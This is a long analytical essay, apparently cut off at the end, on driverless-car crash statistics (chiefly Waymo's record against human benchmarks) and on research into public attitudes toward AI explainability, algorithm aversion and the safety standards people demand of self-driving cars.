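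Until 2025, federal rules made companies report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. To make the two comparable, Teoh and two colleagues read the descriptions of 736 driverless and supervised crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81 percent lower.

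Both analyses show a reduction in injury crashes, but its size differs. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to busy parts of the city, and the IIHS does neither. Waymo's injury rate also differs between the two analyses because the IIHS left out minor complaints. For San Francisco, Waymo found a 90 percent reduction and the IIHS found about 76 percent. For crashes of all severities combined, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in the city, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

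Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers also found reductions in crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that one paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and that a later one, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. None of this work is wholly independent, since even the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

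Some critics accept the numbers but think the average human driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog USA calls it far too low, and Teoh and colleagues point out that it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because their mileage is unknown. Even if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, Waymo's 3 would still be 90 percent fewer than their 29. That comparison doesn't settle how much safer than people a machine ought to be.

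A better objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. Of the 31 crashes with empty cars, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board. Part of the reduction in injuries therefore has nothing to do with driving skill. It probably isn't a large part, because crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 percent, and Waymo says inflation does not depend on whether anyone is in the car. Waymo's injury figures also include people outside its cars, and injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 percent.

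The counts also help show whether surprising decisions, such as sudden braking for a hazard that nobody else can see, cause crashes. Waymo had 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes than the benchmark. They still make up almost half of its injury crashes, 88 of about 183, but a type's share can rise when other types fall more, and Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. The IIHS found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more. These figures show no sign that odd braking makes Waymo's cars more likely to be hit from behind overall. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves around one that has stopped for no visible reason and hits something else.

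### Which system the record describes

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller samples give less precise estimates, and more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so old versions do not dominate the total. But the next update could make the car less safe. If a new version had no serious crashes, about a month of driving at 4 million miles a week could be enough to show that it has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Showing that it is no worse than the version it replaced would take far more driving. If an update doubled Waymo's own rate of serious crashes, a test with the usual 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power would need roughly 800 million miles to detect the change, or nearly four years of driving. Kalra and Paddock foresaw that such comparisons would get harder as fleets became safer,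 because there would be fewer failures to compare. A bad update would also reach many cars at once, so their crashes would not be the independent events that the Poisson calculation assumes.

Human agents answer requests for help from Waymo's cars in confusing situations, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and the agents together. The record might not hold for a company with fewer or less skilled agents, or for Waymo itself if it cut their number.

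The record also covers a limited set of roads. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, the subject of a ban in November 2026, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. And a ride can go badly without a collision. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that preventing crashes and keeping riders safe are different jobs.

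Other companies' cars may be much better or worse, and outsiders usually can't tell. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so the other companies' crash rates can't be calculated. Crash rates can differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. It found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, while cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped operating robotaxis, crashed far more often. Those results are based on about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage,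 so the published record is unlikely to be typical of the industry.

### What one more crash should change

If a Waymo car had a fourth serious crash tomorrow, the record would become 4 against 58, and the estimated reduction would fall from 95 to 93 percent, with an interval of 82 to 98 percent. Someone who already believed the cars were much safer than human drivers would have almost no reason to stop believing it.

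The same crash would matter far more for a new fleet. Imagine an observer who considers just two possibilities, that a fleet has serious crashes as often as human drivers do or only one-twentieth as often. A crash is 20 times as likely in any given mile if the fleet is no better than human drivers, so each crash multiplies the odds of that possibility by 20. Miles without a crash lower them. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence,

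odds that the fleet is no better than human drivers = starting odds × 20ᵏ × e^(−0.95m)

where k is the number of serious crashes so far and m is the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. For an observer who starts out undecided, at even odds, one more crash has these effects:

| Record before the crash | Probability before that the fleet is no better than human drivers | Probability after |
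|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles, no serious crashes | 45% | 94% |
| 14 million miles, no serious crashes | 5% | 54% |
| 271 million miles, 3 serious crashes | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The formula puts the probability in the last row below one in a billion billion, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a mistake in the benchmark is vastly more likely. With so many miles, bad luck is no longer a serious worry, and the remaining doubts are about whether the count measures the right thing. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, argues that people rarely start from ignorance, because a developer takes precautions before putting a car on the road. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. The contributor also notes that old miles are certain to be relevant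 only if nothing important has changed.

The table also helps explain why a strong reaction to a single crash need not be irrational. Most people have never studied Waymo's mileage. If a crash is nearly all they know about robotaxis, they are in the position of the observer in the first row.

### A dangerous situation inside a safe average

The overall count also leaves out where crashes happen. Suppose that one mile in every thousand that the fleet drives runs through road works, which makes about 271,000 miles so far. At their average rate, human drivers would have had 0.058 serious crashes over that distance. Now suppose Waymo's cars have three more serious crashes, all at road works. The overall record would be 6 serious crashes against 58 for human drivers, still 90 percent fewer. At road works, though, the cars would be crashing about 52 times as often as the human average, and even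 the low end of the Poisson interval is 11 times. Even if road works are five times as dangerous as other roads for human drivers, the cars would still be crashing there about ten times as often as people do.

The three serious crashes are unlikely to be a chance cluster, even though anyone who searches a crash record for clusters will eventually find one. If the fleet met a thousand equally rare situations and was exactly as safe as human drivers in all of them, the chance of three serious crashes in at least one of those situations would be only about 3 percent.

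A single crash at road works would prove much less. It would be consistent with a crash rate there anywhere from less than half to nearly a hundred times the human rate. The IIHS study, for example, found three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, and the resulting estimate ranged from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. With over five times the mileage, Waymo now reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected. Cyclists are common enough for the miles to accumulate, but a situation that takes up one mile in a thousand would need about 67 years at Waymo's present pace to reach the 14 million miles in the second row of the table.

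Counting crashes reveals such a problem slowly, and only after several people have been hurt. Engineers who can work out why the first car crashed may be able to find the problem without a second crash. If they find that the software mistook temporary lane markings for permanent ones, they can recreate the scene in simulation, vary it thousands of times and measure how often the car fails. They can at least check what the car recognised and planned to do if the system is modular, but if it is fully opaque they may have to guess at the cause, and a wrong guess leaves the danger in every car that runs the same software.

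## Surveys on explanation, accuracy and high stakes

The public may want to know why an opaque self-driving car acts as it does, even if a good crash record shows that it is safe. Researchers have asked people how much they value explanations and whether they would accept a less accurate system to get them. Experts disagree about whether explainable systems have to be less accurate, but most of these surveys tell people to assume that they do. The surveys mostly concern medicine, hiring and criminal justice, so applying their results to driving takes some guesswork.

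### Rating explanation on its own

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first study, 170 Americans read short descriptions of AI applications and rated how important it was that each was explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

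Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave an average rating of about 3.7, and rated high-stakes applications about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. But high-stakes applications such as parole differ from low-stakes ones such as photo albums in many ways besides the stakes. Almost all the applications that allocated something scarce were also high-stakes, so these surveys could not separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of stakes.

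Study 2 separated the effects of stakes and scarcity by varying both within each scenario. In one scenario, an AI decides who gets a flu vaccine. Each of 84 participants rated all four combinations of high or low stakes and high or low scarcity for this scenario and for four others, about hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and seats for standby passengers. High stakes raised the rated importance of explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The sample was small, partly because 36 of the original 120 people failed comprehension questions twice.

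Nussberger and colleagues tested whether people want explanations only as protection against inaccurate systems. They asked 261 people how important explanations were for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but averaged at least 3.72 at every level. However, respondents didn't have to give anything up to rate explanations as important, so the ratings may overstate how much they value them.

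### Choosing between explanation and accuracy

Study 3B added a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Its 112 participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Study 3C found the same pattern with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

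High stakes therefore made people rate explanation as more important, but also made them more willing to trade it for accuracy. These results are compatible because the ratings measure the value of explanation alone, while the slider measures its value relative to accuracy. For example, someone might value an explanation at 4 units in a mild flu season and 6 in a deadly one, and accuracy at 5 and 10. They would rate explanation as more important in the deadly season, but their preference for accuracy on the slider would also grow, from 1 unit to 4.

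The effect of stakes in Study 3C was tiny, with Nussberger and colleagues reporting d = 0.06. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. At that size, a randomly chosen high-stakes answer would lean further towards accuracy than a randomly chosen low-stakes answer about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if stakes had no effect. The reported effects were larger in Study 3B, where participants could compare the versions (d = 0.12), and for the ratings in Study 2 (d = 0.33).

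These values of d may be too low. The standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed 2, so a difference of 0.85 should give a d of at least 0.43. In Study 3C, the significance test implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the reported difference of 0.28 would give a d of about 0.2, which is still small, and raise the 52 percent to 56 percent. Overall, people leaned towards accuracy by 0.32 points, which implies a mild preference for accuracy at both levels, roughly 0.18 for low stakes and 0.46 for high stakes.

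The slider probably biased answers towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, while a perfectly accurate one is useful even if nobody understands it. Real choices are rarely that extreme. A hospital is more likely to choose between systems that are right 95 and 90 percent of the time, and the slider responses don't show how many of those 5 points people would give up for an explanation.

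The instructions also said that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", but did not say what people might lose without an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have inflated how much participants valued accuracy. It may also explain some of the effect of stakes, since a mistake sounds worse when the flu is deadly. The result might have been different if the instructions had mentioned that explanations help people catch mistakes.

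Nussberger and colleagues worry that people accept what Zittrain calls intellectual debt in the situations where it could do the most damage. Their slider results partly support that worry, but the small effect in Study 3C makes it hard to say that high stakes lead people to accept it.

### Two English citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on people who had thought about explainable AI for five days, whereas most survey respondents have thought about it for a few minutes. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met in Manchester and Coventry, where they heard from and questioned expert witnesses. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the English population, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions.

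The jurors considered four uses of AI and voted in secret for one of three systems each time. The most explainable system was less accurate than a human expert, and the most accurate one gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
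| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Stakes alone can't account for these votes, because a decision about an offender's future is serious too. Many jurors considered what a person could do with the explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to do better next time, while a kidney patient mainly needed to know that there was a match. Many also doubted that recruitment had one right answer and suspected that data about offenders were subjective or biased, so the promised accuracy meant less to them in those cases.

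In the kidney vote, thirteen jurors said it was fairly or very important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore voted against an explanation even though they considered it important.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between health care and the other uses. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems but not be subject to them. Testimony from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner might have changed some votes in either direction. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

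By the jurors' reasoning, emergency braking looks more like stroke diagnosis than recruitment, because speed matters, a collision is clearly a failure, and a pedestrian can't use an explanation to get a better result next time. But jurors also asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis, and people would surely ask the same about a fatal crash.

### Surveys that favour explanation

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers calculate how much each feature influenced the choice. They asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose 12 times between three imaginary hospital systems, with the option of rejecting all three. Whether a physician kept responsibility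 for the decision accounted for 46.8 percent of the total influence on their choices, explanation for 27.3 percent, and performance for only 6.6 percent.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the same survey for 596 people in Singapore. Explanation again received about 28 percent of the weight, while performance received about 9 percent. The gap was smaller in a dermatology survey described in the review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, where explanation received 26.6 percent and accuracy 20.6 percent.

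The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question about explanation, 70.2 percent preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path to one with "a higher accuracy" and an incomprehensible path. The question did not specify how much higher, and patients could reasonably have taken the difference to be trivial because both systems were described as accurate.

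About 28 percent of these patients would accept AI only for minor illnesses, and another 11 percent would not accept it for any illness. In the Danish survey, by contrast, respondents cared little whether a hospital used the system only for less severe diseases. Neither survey tested whether people want more explanation when they are sicker.

### Why the results disagree

Nationality probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Danes and Singaporeans gave explanation almost the same weight when they answered similar questions. In Busch and colleagues' survey, most patients on every continent preferred the explainable system, from 63 percent in Asia to 81 percent in South America.

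A person's role may matter more. Ploug and colleagues cite a survey of industry experts choosing a system for maintaining airplane turbines. The experts gave performance 61 percent of the weight and explanation 20 percent. They might be better able than patients to judge performance figures, but the survey also gave them fewer features to compare.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the options. In a conjoint survey, each version of a feature gets a score for how much it attracts people. Researchers then calculate

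importance of a feature = gap between its best and worst scores ÷ sum of these gaps for all features

A feature therefore looks unimportant if all the versions offered are acceptable. Ploug and colleagues offered no system that performed worse than a physician, because they thought hospitals would not introduce one. The gap was 0.59 for performance and 1.94 for explanation, out of a total of about 7.9. Dividing each gap by the total gives about 7 and 25 percent, close to the published figures. If a worse-than-physician option had tripled the performance gap, performance would have received about 19 percent and explanation 21, without any change in how people felt about the original options.

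In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed by AI. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner, the largest effect in the survey. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points. But among systems at least as good as a general practitioner, the best was only 13.4 points ahead of the worst, so performance would have mattered less than a clinician's presence if the survey had left out the worse AI. The survey did not vary explanation, so it can't show whether performance would have mattered more than explanation.

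The absence of a poorly performing option does not fully explain the difference between the Danish and English results. Adding up the Danish scores gives 0.79 for a system that performs and explains as well as a physician, and −0.57 for one that performs significantly better but explains nothing, so the typical Danish respondent would choose the first. In a similar choice about kidneys, 33 of the 36 English jurors chose the more accurate system. However, the jurors' alternative gave only a partial explanation, which may have made it less attractive than the Danish one.

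The jurors also had five days and a specific patient to think about, while the Danes compared six features at a time in a questionnaire. People give up "significantly better" performance more easily in the abstract than when they imagine a transplant that fails. Measuring how much this mattered would require offering the same options, with the same accuracy figures, to both a jury and a survey panel.

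People's preferences should also depend on how much accuracy they must give up for an explanation. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found that support for algorithms with more equal effects on different groups fell sharply as the algorithms became less accurate than the alternative. If people treat explanation the same way, most could prefer an explainable system that is 1 point less accurate and reject one that is 10 points less accurate. That would reconcile many of the results, but these surveys did not measure how large a loss of accuracy would make people switch.

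### Standards for people and machines

People might also want explanations from machines because they hold machines to a higher standard in general. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, for pretrial release or bank loans. Respondents saw each decision-maker's resulting crime or default rate and how often it wrongly refused white and minority defendants or applicants.

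Bansak and Paulson found that respondents cared most about the crime or default rate and least about the gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful refusal. These priorities were much the same whether a human or an algorithm made the decisions. When the two performed equally well, respondents on average preferred the human, but this preference came from a large group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of about the same size believed the opposite and tended to prefer the algorithm.

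This is evidence against a double standard for performance, at least in courts and banks. The survey did not vary explanation, so it can't show whether people hold a double standard for explanation. Someone could demand the same crash rate from robotaxis and human drivers and still want only the robotaxi company to explain a crash.

The low priority of fairness in average opinion should not settle the matter, because an average can hide the objections of the people most affected. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) found that American welfare claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide on benefits, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, and in Britain they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

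### Explanations that people avoid

People can also want different kinds of explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied explanations that reveal whether an AI's decision is biased, and explanations that help a person combine the AI's prediction with their own knowledge. As a hypothetical example of the second kind, an AI might rate a borrower as risky because of an irregular income. A loan officer who knows the borrower has just started a salaried job could then discount the warning, which would be harder with only a risk score.

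Participants in Chan's main experiment acted as loan officers and allocated real $10,000 loans. Some received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received $1 only if the borrower repaid. They could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see its explanation. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, people whose bonus depended on repayment looked at more predictions but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations.

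Explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-white, and people who learned this were more likely to override its advice. Participants avoided explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. They seem to have been avoiding evidence that they were profiting from discrimination, rather than explanations in general. A robotaxi company could have a similar motive to avoid explanations after a crash, since a faithful one might show that it was at fault.

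A second experiment looked at explanations that improve decisions. Participants who received private information that made an explanation more useful offered 25.6 percent less for it, although they should have offered more. After a short tutorial, their offers rose by 23.7 percent. The amount people will pay for an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help them.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

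Chan's participants made choices that affected their pay, whereas most of the surveys asked people to imagine a system and say what they would want. Nussberger and colleagues chose to study attitudes because few real systems yet offered the public a choice between more and less interpretable versions. They also cite a low-stakes experiment in which people avoided an opaque program that recommended jokes, even though they knew it was more accurate than human recommenders.

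Respondents may also change their minds when their own health or safety is at stake. The Danes were not waiting for a diagnosis when they answered. Ploug and colleagues consider this an advantage for setting general policy, since distress could distort the answers, but it makes the survey less useful for predicting what a frightened patient, or a passenger in a car that has just braked for no visible reason, will do.

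A robotaxi passenger is probably choosing between the robotaxi and a bus, a human driver or staying at home, not between a safer car and one that explains itself. Price and waiting time also affect the choice. Someone who said in a survey that explanations were essential might ride every day without asking for one.

The surveys also told people how accurate the system was, which removed one of the best reasons to want an explanation. Passengers usually don't have that information. When the car stops suddenly on an empty road, an explanation may be their only way to judge whether it made a mistake, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to want one.

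## Experiments on how people react to machine errors

Passengers judge a car by what they see it do and what they hear about it. In experiments, researchers can control which mistakes people see and observe whether those people keep using the machine. Some people stop using a machine that still performs better than they do, while others follow one they saw fail minutes earlier.

### Losing confidence after seeing an error

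The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both and some did neither. After each of these predictions, they learned how the student had actually done. All participants then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

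People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, and the same thing happened in all four studies that varied what people saw. In the largest, 1,036 people guessed where American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants by 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the choices:

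| What participants had seen | Share who bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of predictions | 54% |
| Only their own | 60% |
| Only the model's | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

People were less willing to bet on the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own, larger errors did not reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. This cost them money, because the model would have earned an average bonus of 49 cents, while their own guesses earned 30 cents.

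It is reasonable for people who expected a nearly perfect model to lose some confidence in it after seeing it make errors. The choices of people who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones are harder to defend, because 83 percent of them, across the five studies, had seen the model outperform the human. In the airline study, they reported more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.36 against 2.90 on a five-point scale), yet 58 percent bet on their own predictions. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop was still statistically significant in three of the four studies.

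Another of their experiments may help explain attitudes to driving. Some participants had an easy target, earning money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were more confident in themselves than participants with harder targets, and less likely to choose the model. Most experienced drivers find driving easy, so they may be similarly reluctant to let a machine do it. But people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own, which is closer to the choice between a robotaxi and a taxi.

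### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested a remedy. They told participants that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it.

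A later study in the same paper varied how far people could adjust the model's predictions. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have valued having some say more than being able to correct large mistakes. People who could adjust the predictions also kept more confidence in the model after seeing it err.

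Giving people more freedom to change a model's predictions did not always improve their results. In the study of airline passengers, people who could change half of the predictions by any amount chose to use the model 77 percent of the time, but they made such large changes that they did no better overall than the group that could not change anything. A robotaxi company might therefore do better to let passengers choose a gentler driving style or ask the car to pull over than to let them take the wheel whenever they feel uneasy. However, nobody in these experiments was in a moving car, and a passenger frightened by a sudden stop may want more than a small amount of control.

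### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite result. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured

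weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

so 0 means that someone ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

The preference for algorithms also appeared in predictions of which songs would be popular and whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 specialist researchers and paid them for accurate forecasts. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

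The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of them compared it with other people. In the airline study, a small majority of the people who had seen no predictions also chose the model. Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People new to a machine may therefore think well of it until they first see it fail.

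### Later studies and meta-analyses

Newer experiments confirm that errors reduce use, but they don't confirm that people always overreact. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

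Under the auction's rules, the best bid was 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If that chance had matched the demonstration, the bids should have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were lower but fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, which looks like general caution combined with a weak response to errors. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.

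Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy tasks to have a stronger negative effect, since they are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' general expectations of AI, however, fell slightly more after easy failures. A car that fails at something any learner driver could do may therefore look worse without losing many more riders, although driving errors can be frightening in a way that a badly drawn diagram is not.

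*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites *To err is human, not algorithmic*, a 2021 paper by Renier and colleagues, for the finding that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans after errors, whatever the context or severity.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly address the broader question of whether people prefer humans or machines. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). Few passengers need a ride tailored to their personality, so on this account their reaction to a driverless car depends mainly on whether they think it drives better than a person. Results varied widely even when both conditions held. With eight outliers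 excluded, the paper's supplement estimates that 80 percent of similar studies would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines results from 76,142 people and finds a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). This means a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56 percent of the time. The aversion was stronger in transportation and public safety, but it has shrunk over two decades and is smaller in more realistic studies. The paper found the most negative responses to machines with bodies, whereas the other meta-analysis found more appreciation for physical robots than for software. A driverless car is a physical robot, so neither study's average reliably predicts how people will react to one.

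Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments in *Interaction Context is Key* and found that remedies had a modest effect, with an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting, such as telling people how many others had found an algorithm useful, worked best, at 0.55 standard deviations. Such information could increase ridership, but it would improve the calibration of trust only if the other users had good reason for their opinion.

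### How safe people want driverless cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) examined how many deaths people would tolerate from driverless cars, which experiments on prediction cannot show. It surveyed 499 people in China. Instead of asking them directly how much safer the cars should be, it had half of them judge risks from human-driven vehicles and half judge the same risks from self-driving ones. A typical item described one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents said whether they would never accept that risk, find it hard or easy to accept, or fully accept it.

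The researchers then fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle:

share who accept the risk = a − b × log(risk)

With the two curves, they could find the risk that a given share of people would accept from each kind of vehicle and divide one by the other. On average, people accepted four to five times as much risk of death from human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and found a similar ratio. The levels that half of each group accepted were far below the actual risk of dying on the road:

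| Road deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual | 8.5 | 18.8 |

Half of the Korean respondents therefore rejected a risk from human drivers that was one-eighth of the risk they already lived with. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times the level that half the respondents accepted. People who reject today's road risk on a questionnaire still use the roads every day, so the absolute limits they state predict their behavior poorly. The ratio is probably more informative because both groups answered the same questions.

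Waymo's record for serious crashes would meet a demand for cars four or five times as safe as human drivers. Even the low end of the estimate in the section on crash records was 85 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or nearly seven times as safe. But the survey ratio was for deaths, and Waymo's record is still too short to be sure it meets that ratio for deaths alone.

In another experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". The students accepted less risk from the self-driving car, and lower trust in its driving explained the difference better than fear did. Some of them may not have believed that the car was equally safe, which would lower their acceptance even if they held cars and drivers to the same standard.

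### Drivers who think they are better than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) links people's high safety demands for autonomous vehicles to their opinion of their own driving. Participants wanted autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers, and the safer they thought their own driving was, the more safety they required. They also overestimated how safely they drove. A car that is safer than the average driver would not seem like an improvement to someone who thinks they drive more safely than the car.

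Some drivers who believe they are safer than average are right. If 100 drivers cover the same distance, and 90 of them have 0.5 crashes per million miles while 10 have 5.5, the average is 1.0 and 90 percent of the drivers crash less often than average. A self-driving car with 0.8 crashes per million miles would crash 20 percent less often than the average driver but 60 percent more often than each of the 90 careful drivers. The careful drivers would be sensible to keep driving themselves, although everyone would benefit if the other ten switched.

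Illusion still matters, because not everyone can be among the careful 90. A passenger and a regulator can reasonably use different standards, because the passenger compares the car with their own driving, while the regulator has to consider everyone whose driving it would replace.

### Whether the double standard costs lives

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks that these demands kill people. According to Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day without making the news, while a few stalled robotaxis do. The argument runs as follows:

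1. Driverless cars already crash much less often than human drivers where they operate.
2. People demand near-perfection from them and compare them with an idealised human driver.
3. This demand slows their adoption, so people drive more miles themselves.
4. Some of those people, and others around them, die in crashes that driverless cars would have avoided.

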